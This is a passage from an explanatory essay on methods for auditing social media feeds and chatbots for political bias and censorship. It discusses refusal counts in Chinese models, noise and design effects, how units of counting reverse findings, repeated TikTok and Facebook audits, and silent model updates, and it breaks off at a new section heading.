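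Some Chinese providers run a separate filter that blocks a request and returns an error, and the researchers counted these blocks as refusals. Because a company has to install such a filter deliberately, reporting the blocks separately from the model's own refusals would give a minimum figure for deliberate restriction. The models also tended to dodge requests in Chinese that they had refused outright in English, so refusal rates alone would understate the restriction in Chinese.

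The strongest evidence of intent comes from outside the counts, as it did with the SABRE reservation system. Since August 2023, rules have required Chinese providers to uphold "core socialist values", prevent content that undermines national unity, and submit to a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu quote a 2025 report in which the Chinese regulator said that companies' systems had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, dates from before the rules. This fits the theory of deliberate restriction, although ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins. Deliberate restriction is therefore well documented, but its share of DeepSeek's 36 per cent is unknown.

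The American models in these comparisons may be a flawed baseline because their training data can also reflect Chinese censorship. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature that traced Chinese propaganda into CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models, but adds that this does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. If American models have absorbed some of the same gaps, comparing Chinese models with them understates the total effect of censorship on the Chinese models.

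### Tests built on realistic requests

People usually ask a chatbot to explain a policy, draft a letter or summarise the news, rather than to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". A model's questionnaire score may be a poor guide to how it does these tasks.

Debevc and colleagues let the models answer the Political Compass statements in their own words, then classified the answers. When the Qwen models also reasoned before answering, their scores were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than under forced choice. The comparison uses only 12 matching configurations per model, but it suggests that forced choice can understate a lean as well as exaggerate one.

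The researchers also checked whether political roles affected a practical task, detecting hate speech. Some roles had moved a model's questionnaire score by several points, but the choice of role typically changed a model's estimated probability that a text was hateful by no more than 0.14. A platform that wanted to know whether a model would moderate posts fairly would learn little from the model's position on the chart.

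IssueBench, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2026, instead tests models on the kind of writing help that users request. According to Bernardelle and colleagues, it found persistent biases that differed from issue to issue. A single left–right score would hide that variation, because left and right leanings on different issues can cancel out.

Fortune reports that Anthropic's model Claude scored 94 per cent for political even-handedness on the company's own evaluation. A developer that designs such a test chooses the topics, the wording and the definition of even-handedness, so its score can be compared with another company's only if both ran the same test. A test in which users never mention their politics would also miss the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found.

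An outside auditor could test a chatbot's even-handedness in the airport dispute by asking it for a leaflet in favour of the airport and, in a separate conversation, for one against the airport. She would keep the requests otherwise identical and compare the length and quality of the leaflets and the number of warnings attached to each. As in the résumé test, she writes both requests herself, so she does not have to estimate how common each side is or where the political centre is. But she has to assume that both sides deserve equally good help, which is harder to defend if one of them wants a leaflet based on a false claim.

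## How much evidence a count carries

An auditor who asks a chatbot for two leaflets, one for the airport and one against it, will find differences between them even if the chatbot favours neither side, because even identical requests produce different texts. She therefore can't infer much from a difference between the two sides until she knows how much responses to the same request vary. She also needs to know how much information her count contains, which is often far less than the number of items suggests.

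### Twin accounts and identical questions

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, when they studied how far Google and Bing tailor results to each user. Two people can get different results for the same search for reasons unrelated to who they are. The company may have updated its index between their searches, its data centres may hold different copies, or it may be testing a new ranking on some users. Earlier searches can also change the results. When the researchers searched Google for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing retailer, the results included the retailer's shops in Hawaii.

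They therefore sent each search from all the accounts at the same moment, to the same data centre and from neighbouring internet addresses, and waited 11 minutes between searches. They also included a duplicate of one of the test accounts in each experiment, so any difference between the two accounts' results had to be noise.

In a test with 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, two fresh accounts repeated each person's searches at the same time. The fresh accounts sometimes got different results from each other, so the researchers counted as personalisation only the extra differences between a real user and a fresh account. These came to 11.7 per cent of results on Google and 15.8 per cent on Bing. With only one fresh account, they would have counted all the differences as personalisation.

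Noise can be much greater in a feed. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two bots that behaved identically at the same time. On average, the videos in one bot's feed shared only 10 per cent of their hashtags with those in the other's. Across other accounts with the same settings, the overlap ranged from 2 to 28 per cent. If an auditor gave one account to a supporter of the airport and another to an opponent and found a 10 per cent overlap, two identical accounts could have produced the same result.

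Chatbots vary less, at least on questions of fact. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions about Russian disinformation to four chatbots. Repeating a question changed whether the answer supported the false claim in 3 to 4 per cent of cases for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, and in 17 per cent for Gemini. This means about two of Gemini's 13 answers changed from one run to the next, while an average run contained fewer than two false answers. An auditor who ran the questions once could easily have reported twice Gemini's usual rate of false answers, or none.

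### Counting independent observations

Repeating a question reveals the noise, but it adds less evidence than the growing total of answers implies. A pollster who asked one person the same question 400 times would not have a sample of 400. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. If an auditor has *n* observations in clusters of *m*, then

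effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the observations within a cluster are. If answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, ρ is 0 and the effective size is *n*. If all the answers to each question are identical, ρ is 1 and the effective size is the number of questions.

The chatbot study collected 416 answers, 32 to each of its 13 questions. If ρ were 0.5, the divisor would be 1 + 31 × 0.5 = 16.5, and the effective size would be about 25. The study found that 5 per cent of answers supported a false claim. The margin of error on that figure would be about 2 percentage points with 416 independent answers, but about 8.5 points with 25. A rate cannot fall below zero, so the real range is lopsided. One false answer in 25 independent ones is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 20 per cent.

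The 0.5 is only an illustration, but the study's data allow an estimate of ρ for another outcome, links to the Pravda network. The 416 answers consist of 52 pairings of a chatbot with a question, each repeated eight times. According to the appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, 47 of these pairings produced no Pravda links. In three pairings, all eight answers contained one, and in the remaining two, six and four answers did. These counts imply a ρ of about 0.87 within a pairing and an effective size of about 58. Asking each question eight times therefore gave little more information about how common such links are than asking it once would have. Grouping the answers by question alone gives a ρ of about 0.14, because the four chatbots behaved differently, but the effective size is still only 78.

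Even modest similarity within clusters can greatly reduce the evidence a count carries when the clusters are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots name in their answers, measured a ρ of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the uncertainty in a model's score was three times as large as it would appear if the passages were ignored.

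Miller also worked out how much repetition can help in an example where questions range evenly from those a model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Asking each question four times halves the variance of the average score. Even unlimited repetition would remove only two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An auditor limited to 416 answers from four chatbots will therefore usually learn more by asking 104 questions once than 13 questions eight times. She should still repeat a few of them to measure the noise.

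Clustering does not weaken every comparison. If two chatbots answer the same questions, the difficulty of each question affects both, so the auditor can compare them question by question. Miller calculates that this reduces the variance of the difference by a third when the chatbots' scores have a correlation of 0.5. *Who Gets Named* likewise applied the design effect to comparisons between prompts but not to comparisons between models. An audit with 13 questions can give decent evidence that one chatbot does worse than another on those questions, but little evidence of how often either goes wrong in general.

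### Thousands of videos from four searches

Finkelstein and colleagues made no such allowance when they compared search results about China on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. They treated each video as a separate observation and ran chi-square tests, which measure how far counts depart from what chance would produce. For critical videos the statistic was 233. If the videos were independent, a value that high would occur by chance about once in 10<sup>50</sup> tests.

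The 3,435 videos came in lists, and all the videos in a list share a search term, a platform and a fortnight in July 2024. One ranking rule or one prolific uploader could have affected dozens of them at once. The large number of videos helps describe those particular searches. But for a claim about how TikTok generally treats subjects sensitive to Beijing, the number of independent observations is closer to four, the number of search terms, than to 3,435.

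TikTok had the smallest share of critical videos for all four terms. If each platform had been equally likely to come last each time, the chance of TikTok coming last for all four would have been 1 in 81. Two of the terms, Uyghur and Xinjiang, concern the same people and region, and counting them as one raises the chance to 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent. This is still evidence of a difference between the platforms, but much weaker evidence than a chance of 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> would be. Neither figure helps determine whether the cause was the ranking or a shortage of uploads.

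Törnberg and Schimmel tested across models instead. They had 30,990 answers, but they based their main claim on all six models moving further right for a conservative asker than left for a progressive one. If the direction of this imbalance were random for each model, there would be 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 equally likely patterns. The imbalance would go the same way in all six models in two of those patterns, a probability of 2/64, or about 3 per cent.

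That test has the opposite weakness, because its p-value can never fall below 2/64 with six models. With five, the minimum is 2/32, which misses the usual 5 per cent threshold however large the effect. The test also assumes that the models are independent, although two of the six come from OpenAI. More elaborate corrections for clustering are also unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) reports that, on panels of 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false positives 5 per cent of the time give them 8 to 12 per cent of the time, and that the standard advice is to have about 50 clusters.

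An auditor who can create more accounts can repeat the whole experiment, as Kaplan and colleagues did in their study of how to get rid of unwanted topics on TikTok. Within each run they pooled the videos from two identically treated accounts and tested them as 400 independent observations, which probably overstated the certainty of that run. But they ran the experiment five times for each of three topics, with new accounts. Marking videos "Not Interested" worked better than skipping them by a statistically significant margin in ten of the 15 runs, so a team that had run the experiment only once would have had a one-in-three chance of missing the difference.

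### Websites or individual links

An auditor also has to decide what to count, and this choice can reverse a finding. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, by Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues, was published in *Science* in July 2023 and used data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. The researchers compared the political news that people could have seen in their feeds with the news they did see after Facebook's algorithm had ranked it. They found that segregation, the extent to which liberals and conservatives see different news, was high and increased from the first stage to the second.

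They had counted in two ways, by website and by individual link. In a letter to the journal, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023) pointed out that the increase in the overall sample appeared only in the analysis by website. In the analysis by link, segregation was higher before ranking and hardly changed after it.

Suppose two news websites each publish one article for the airport and one against it, and people read only the articles they agree with. The feed's ranking then happens to favour the supporting article from one site and the opposing article from the other.

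| | Readers before ranking | Readers after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, article for the airport | 50 supporters | 80 supporters |
| Site A, article against | 50 opponents | 20 opponents |
| Site B, article for the airport | 50 supporters | 20 supporters |
| Site B, article against | 50 opponents | 80 opponents |

Counts by website show the audience on both sites going from an even mix to an 80:20 split, so the algorithm appears to have driven readers apart. But counts by article show that the two groups were completely separate both before and after. Supporters read 100 articles in favour of the airport and none against it in each period.

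Counting by link seems better than counting by website for measuring segregation, since a website can publish articles that appeal to opposite sides. González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warned in their article that counting by website would understate segregation. Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance* reports that Green and colleagues found the same gap between the two counts in 2025, on both Facebook and Twitter.

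In their reply to Messing, González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out that even with the better count, which is of links, segregation rose after ranking for news that friends and pages had shared, and among users with a strong interest in politics. In Facebook groups, the algorithm reduced segregation substantially. An overall figure near zero can therefore hide effects in opposite directions. They also noted that another measure, how much the news people saw clustered at the two ideological extremes, rose after ranking with either unit.

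The two sides also disagreed over a separate experiment in the same issue, which compared the ranked feed with a chronological one among about 23,000 users. Messing cited its finding that the ranked feed showed people less political content from their own side. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the ranked feed showed people more like-minded posts, and that the experiment was not designed to measure segregation across the whole platform. Both descriptions could be accurate, since most like-minded posts need not be political.

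Messing's criticism holds against the broad claim that ranking increased segregation on Facebook, but not against the narrower claims about friends, pages and politically interested users, although he considered those effects small. In a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, he wrote that the broad claim had been the main evidence that might support the journal's cover line, "Wired to Split".

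### Many comparisons, a few headlines

The more comparisons an auditor makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look suspicious by chance. An auditor who tests 60 independent hashtags, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, should expect three false alarms and has a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A common correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5 per cent to about 0.08 per cent.

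The 2023 comparison of TikTok and Instagram also covered 60 hashtags. It did not use significance tests, but a similar problem arises when people single out the largest ratios. If ordinary hashtags typically have two Instagram posts for every one on TikTok, and about two-thirds of them fall within a factor of three of that ratio, the largest of 60 ratios would usually be about 25:1 even if neither company interfered. The critics' example of #Potus, at 19:1, is consistent with this. On the same assumptions, a ratio of 206:1, as for #HongKongProtests, would turn up in fewer than one study in a thousand. Selecting outliers can therefore explain much of what politicians quoted from the report, but not the Hong Kong figures.

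An auditor can also choose among measures after seeing the results. When Mosnar and colleagues compared TikTok feeds by the share of hashtags they had in common, feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar to each other as feeds within the United States. When they counted two videos as similar if even one hashtag matched, similarity was roughly 65 per cent between countries and 80 to 90 per cent within the United States. A researcher could therefore make the difference look dramatic or reassuringly small by choosing which measure to report.

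The usual protection is to decide on the hypotheses and measures before collecting the data. Finkelstein and colleagues, for example, had predicted that TikTok would return more favourable and neutral videos than the other platforms, but it did not do so consistently. They then suggested that the Chinese government may prefer to steer people away from all political content about China, even flattering content. They rightly labelled this idea post-hoc and speculative, because an explanation built to fit a set of results needs new results to test it.

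### From the ratio to the accusation

Suppose an auditor uses twin accounts, runs enough independent searches and chooses one comparison in advance, and still finds the fivefold gap between the airport's supporters and opponents. How confident should she be that the app suppresses opponents?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the count = odds before the count × (probability of the count with suppression ÷ probability of the count without it)

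The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses it to assess tests in which people try to provoke AI models into harmful behaviour. If a method of attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against both safe and unsafe models, its success is no evidence that a model is unsafe. Similarly, a lopsided count is evidence of suppression only to the extent that it is more likely with suppression than without.

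If 60 per cent of apps that suppress opponents showed a fivefold gap, and 15 per cent of apps that don't showed one anyway because of differences in uploads, users and search terms, the likelihood ratio would be 4. One reader has seen a leaked memo about the airport that makes suppression as likely as not, so her prior odds are 1:1. Another has no particular reason for suspicion and puts the chance at 2 per cent, or odds of 1:49.

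| | Leaked memo (50% before the count) | No prior evidence (2% before the count) |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent causes still open (60% against 15%) | 80% | 8% |
| Innocent causes mostly ruled out (60% against 1%) | 98% | 55% |

In the first row, both readers have become more suspicious, but one now thinks the app is probably guilty and the other thinks it is probably innocent. Both conclusions are reasonable. The same ratio can convince someone who knows that TikTok told moderators to censor videos about Tiananmen Square in 2019, but not someone who doesn't know this.

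In the second row, the auditor has measured the uploads and matched the users, so only 1 per cent of innocent apps would still show the gap. The likelihood ratio rises to 60, and even the sceptic would think suppression slightly more likely than not. Collecting ten times as many videos in the same way would not have this effect, because the 15 per cent comes from innocent differences between the two sides rather than from chance.

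An auditor applying Bayes' rule also can't use the same evidence twice. If the residents' group became suspicious because its members kept seeing ten supporting videos for every opposing one, their prior already includes that ratio. An audit that repeats their searches and finds ten to one again would mostly confirm their original count, so it should add little to their suspicion.

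## When an audit is repeated and the result changes

The airport's opponents could answer some of these doubts by having another team repeat the audit, but if the result changed, readers couldn't tell why from the two numbers alone. Suppose one team finds in March 2025 that the app shows opponents' videos a fifth as often as expected, and another team repeats the study in March 2026 and finds that it shows them two-thirds as often as expected. The app's defenders will say that the original audit was wrong, and its critics will say that the company has quietly changed its ranking.

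### Why two audits can disagree

A repeated audit may give a different result for several reasons, each of which can be tested in its own way. The original audit may contain an error, such as a script that labelled some opponents' videos as supporters' videos. The later team may have used different search terms or counted in a different way. Both teams may have used the same method and drawn different videos by chance. The app may also have changed during the year.

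| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the original | Rerun the original code on the original data, and check the labels by hand | The fivefold gap does not reappear |
| Different sample or measure | Run the old and new methods on the same day | The two methods disagree |
| Chance | Repeat one method within days, using fresh accounts | Results vary as much as the two audits did |
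| Changed system | Run the old method again, unchanged | The result has moved by more than the day-to-day variation |

Suppose the later team runs the old method in March 2026 and gets a gap of 3, then 2.8 when it repeats the test a week later. These results are close, so chance seems to matter little, though several repeats would show this better than one. The team's own method gives 1.5. The gap measured by the old method has fallen from 5 to 3 in a year, a factor of about 1.7, and switching to the new method accounts for another factor of 2. If the original figure is correct, both changes in the app and the change of method contributed to the disagreement.

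Few teams run both methods. NewsGuard's audit of chatbots and the one by Alyukov and colleagues, for example, differed in questions, wording and coding. Even a real change in the app's output may not come from its ranking. A referendum on the airport, for instance, could have changed what people upload and watch. To separate these causes, an auditor needs a record of what was on the app at the time of each audit.

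### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues, whose identical TikTok bots were shown very different feeds, were repeating earlier audits, mainly Boeker and Urman's *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) and *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024). Both had used sock-puppet accounts to measure how watching, liking and following affect what TikTok's For You feed shows.

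The repetition took about nine person-months spread over five months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked parts that the team had to reconstruct, and the link to the 2024 study's code did not work. The papers also left out details such as how long a bot should watch a video in some scenarios. Boeker and Urman's bots had looked for videos about a sports event held the same year, which few people would still be posting about in 2025.

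TikTok had changed too. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the structure of the web page changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five of the bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned bots so quickly that the team could not run the audit there.

The researchers collected their data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's study. They ran 17 scenarios on TikTok's website, each with two new accounts running at the same time. In most scenarios, the control account only watched videos, and the personalised account differed from it in one respect. Each account watched 1,000 videos, 250 in each of four sessions about a day apart.

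| Factor | Scenarios | What the personalised account did differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Nothing, to measure noise |
| Location | 4 | Appeared to be in Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine instead of the United States |
| Watching | 7 | Watched selected videos for longer, from 50 to 400 per cent of their length |
| Liking | 3 | Liked random videos, videos on chosen topics, or videos by 30 popular creators |
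| Following | 2 | Followed five or ten random creators per session |

Boeker and Urman found that following a creator affected the feed most and that watching mattered about as much as liking. In the 2025 audit, watching had the strongest effect and following the second strongest, while liking had a clear effect only when the account liked videos on consistent topics. The earlier studies also found that watching more than 75 per cent of a video added little. In the new audit, watching only part of a video had little effect, but playing it four times had a strong effect.

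Some findings held up. Videos matching the accounts' chosen topics made up about 36 per cent of the feed, within the 30 to 50 per cent range the 2024 study reported for personalised videos.

The change could mean that TikTok now learns more from what people watch than from what they deliberately like or follow, but a flaw in the earlier work may explain part of the difference. Mosnar and colleagues noticed that some bots in that work had watched the videos they were supposed to be interested in for a smaller share of their length than other videos. That would have made watching look less influential than it was.

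### Two measures, opposite conclusions

The answer also depended on how the researchers measured personalisation. They compared the first 125 videos with the last 125 on two measures. The first was the average number of plays, which should fall further for a personalised account than for its control, because TikTok tends to show more niche videos as it learns a user's tastes. The second was how similar the two accounts' feeds were, judged by whether their videos had a hashtag in common. The feeds should become less alike if personalisation is working.

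| What the personalised account did | Popularity, control account | Popularity, personalised account | Similarity of the two feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% | −2% |
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% | Likes +9%, follows +2% |

When measured by popularity, liking and following had a large effect, while watching seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. When measured by similarity, watching was the only action that made the feeds diverge, and random likes made them more alike. Two auditors could have followed good practice by choosing a measure in advance and still reached opposite conclusions because they chose different measures.

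The popularity figures also give reason to suspect noise. The control accounts' popularity fell by 66 per cent in the scenarios where the personalised account liked videos on chosen topics or by popular creators, but by 18 per cent in the scenarios with random likes or follows, even though the control accounts behaved the same way in both sets. That 48-point difference is about as large as the apparent effect of random likes and follows, which is 49 points.

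Mosnar and colleagues repeated four of the scenarios with new accounts and found no significant differences, which they took as proof that their method was robust. But with only two runs of each scenario, they could have missed a substantial difference.

### Likes that TikTok may never have registered

After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their bots. The watch history matched the bots' actions almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most of the bots. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Following on the website did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts.

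The new ranking of influences is therefore doubtful. If TikTok never registered the follows, the audit could not measure how much weight its recommender gives to following. The missing records do not prove that the recommender did not use the actions, since TikTok might process them without including them in the data it releases. But the experiment cannot show whether the recommender now gives less weight to likes or the website no longer passes them on.

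The same problem affects the more detailed finding that accounts that liked videos on chosen topics saw fewer such videos at first, then many more after around 1,000 videos. Mosnar and colleagues suggested that TikTok first explores a user's interests and later exploits them. But if TikTok did not register the likes, they cannot have caused the rise. It is also unclear how much data supports the increase, because four sessions of 250 videos total 1,000.

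Together, a flaw in the old watching scenarios and a fault in the new following scenarios could reverse the order of the two factors without any change in TikTok's ranking. The earlier teams had not released the videos their bots saw, so Mosnar and colleagues could not test whether the content or the algorithm had changed. An auditor can avoid the website's problem by using the mobile app, as Kaplan and colleagues later did.

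### Facebook's emergency measures

A system can also change during a study. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the 2020 election experiment on Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal ranked feed. Meta, which owns both platforms, funded the research and supplied 12 of the paper's co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication.

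People on the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms than people on the ranked feed. Their daily use was 37 per cent above that of the average American monthly user, compared with 73 per cent above for the ranked feed, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University. People on the chronological feed also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or knowledge.

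In an experiment on Facebook, untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, which seemed to show that the company's algorithm protected people from misinformation. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment. These changes, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible around the election, altered the ranked feed, which served as the control.

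Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a Meta dataset that recorded how often users viewed links. They sorted more than a thousand news sources by their ratings for factual reporting and found that the untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. They concluded that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of the 40.9 per cent.

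A rough calculation shows how much the measures could have widened the gap between the feeds. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. If the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, without them, and the gap would shrink from 41 to 22 per cent. But the measures were in place for only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, starting on 3 November. If people saw similar amounts of content each day, the ranked feed's share without the measures would have been about 68, a gap of 32 per cent.

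Under either assumption, the ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, so the letter weakens the finding but does not reverse it.

The 24 per cent is uncertain because it comes from comparing counts before, during and after the measures, with no control group. An election could lower the untrustworthy share by drawing readers to mainstream news, whatever Facebook did. The critics noted that a surge in election misinformation could instead have hidden part of the measures' effect. The critics also defined untrustworthy content by the news source, whereas Guess and colleagues had counted any post from an account with at least two reports against it. *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024), a press release from the senior author's university, University College Dublin, changed "around 24%" to "at least 24%".

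Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found, using browsing data from 1.3 million Americans, that Facebook's November 2020 intervention reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their month-to-month traffic.

### The reply and the editors' response

Guess and colleagues replied that their results concerned "the feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time of the study". They agreed that readers should not apply the findings to algorithms used at other times, but maintained that the paper's overall conclusions stood. The paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but it had not reported the 63 changes.

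*Science* published the letter with an editorial, Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, said that the paper needed no correction but that people who cited it should know about the concerns. "There's an election coming up, and we care about people citing this paper," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

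Thorp also asked Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, whether Meta should have been more open with the researchers. Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the research team had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming.

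Bagchi and colleagues warned more broadly that a company could improve its results while under study, because it can read in a preregistration what researchers will measure and does not have to announce changes to its algorithm. They offered no evidence that Meta had done so, and the election is an obvious alternative explanation for the timing of its changes.

Random assignment still ensured that the two groups differed only by chance apart from their feeds, so the comparison is sound for the feeds that Facebook ran during those 13 weeks. It cannot show what the ranked feed would have done under the previous summer's rules or after Meta dropped the measures in March 2021. It also does not contradict the experiment on X, which found a shift in political opinions but tested a different platform in a different year.

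An audit's result can depend on the month in which it is run, even when the ranking rule stays the same. Pisani and colleagues used their model of Italian Twitter to simulate a switch from the ranked feed to a chronological one in each month of their data. The switch increased engagement in about a third of the months but not in the others. Even a perfect experiment could therefore give opposite results in different months.

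*Knowledge Decays* calls this a problem of temporal validity, which is whether a finding from one time still holds at another. It argues that other errors matter more for most social science questions, but that findings about online behaviour go out of date quickly enough to make temporal validity a central concern.

### One model name, several systems

Auditors of language models face the same problem, often without any visible sign that the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced the name "deepseek-chat", which programs use to reach DeepSeek's model, and found that it referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. An auditor who tested "deepseek-chat" at the beginning and end of that period would have tested different models.

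Some companies also offer dated model versions that are meant to stay fixed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether results for one of them hold over time. Models acted as a venture capital investor deciding whether to fund a start-up and how much to invest. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to a dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and another 5,400 with identical prompts in September 2026.

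In 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. A year later the difference was €12,966, and a preference for founders with French names, equal to 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared.

Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the 2026 run to measure how much the model's results varied between runs. The advantage for elite universities was almost unchanged, at 0.38 standard deviations against 0.37, whereas it had been 0.47 in 2025. Variation between runs is therefore a less likely explanation for the change since 2025. However, the evidence for a change comes from the overall pattern, because no single change remained statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for the small number of founder names (36) and for testing nine effects at once.

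The cause is also unknown because Facchini did not store the model version returned with each answer in 2025. OpenAI may have replaced the model or changed the settings, filters or hardware around it.

A bias can also shift between model versions to an outcome that the old measure doesn't capture. In 2025 DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds.

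An older audit can still be right about the direction of an effect after its size has changed. In all 16 runs, across models from five companies, founders from elite universities received more money.

### The website and the programming interface

Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a script send thousands of requests, while most people use a website or app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) explains that the chat interface can add moderation filters and instructions, which may greatly change the answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports in its title that test scores do not reliably carry over from the API to chat interfaces.

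In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream evolutionary biologists reject, on a scale from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, ratings from xAI's Grok 4 on the website ranged from 10 to 92. About two weeks later, they were between 70 and 75. Its ratings through the API averaged about 25 throughout.

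On 7 November, between the two tests, Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's instructions, but xAI published no documentation. An auditor using only the API would have seen no change.

By February 2026 the gap had reversed for a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast. Its average score for the claim was 75 through the API, but on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs. The researchers interpreted the zeros as a malfunction because the model gave no reasons for them. Other models' scores also differed between the two interfaces, in both directions, so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction to API results.

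### What to record

A later team can tell whether the system or the method changed only if the original auditors recorded what they tested. For a language model, the record should include the exact version requested and the version named in each response. It should also include the date and time of every request, since Grok's website ratings changed within two weeks. Finally, it should state whether the auditors used the API, the website or an app, and whether they were logged in.

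Auditors should record the temperature, any instructions given to the model, whether it could search the web, and any settings left at the default, because a company can change the defaults. They also need to keep the exact prompts, the full answers and the scoring rules. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts because the files from both years were identical.

For a feed, a similar record covers each account's history, location and actions, and every item it was shown. Mosnar and colleagues' data request shows why an auditor should also check which actions the platform registered.

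Auditors cannot always obtain this information. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models through APIs, seven of which also run chatbots. None of the seven disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using, so an auditor of a chatbot website may have to record the displayed model name and the time, and accept that the version is unknown. Six of the nine companies also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

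Even a fully documented audit cannot be repeated on a model that the company has withdrawn. Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service, and OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027. This matters for regulation because New York City requires employers who use AI hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias, and accepts the result for up to a year. Audits of platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act have a similar weakness, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns that their results may not describe a platform's behaviour days or weeks later.

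Auditors can at least check whether a model has changed between full audits. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that repeatedly requests a single token, a word or part of a word, and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The test can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only where an API reveals those probabilities. A detected change may not affect the behaviour the audit measured, so the auditor has to repeat the audit to find out.

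## Designs that can support a claim of amplification or suppression

On 22 January 2026, investors led by Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle took control of TikTok's US business, leaving ByteDance with a minority stake. Many American users soon complained that the app had started blocking or burying videos about immigration raids, the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis. They could point to a motive as well as the timing, because Ellison is an ally of President Trump. California's governor called for an investigation.

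### Comparison topics, before and after

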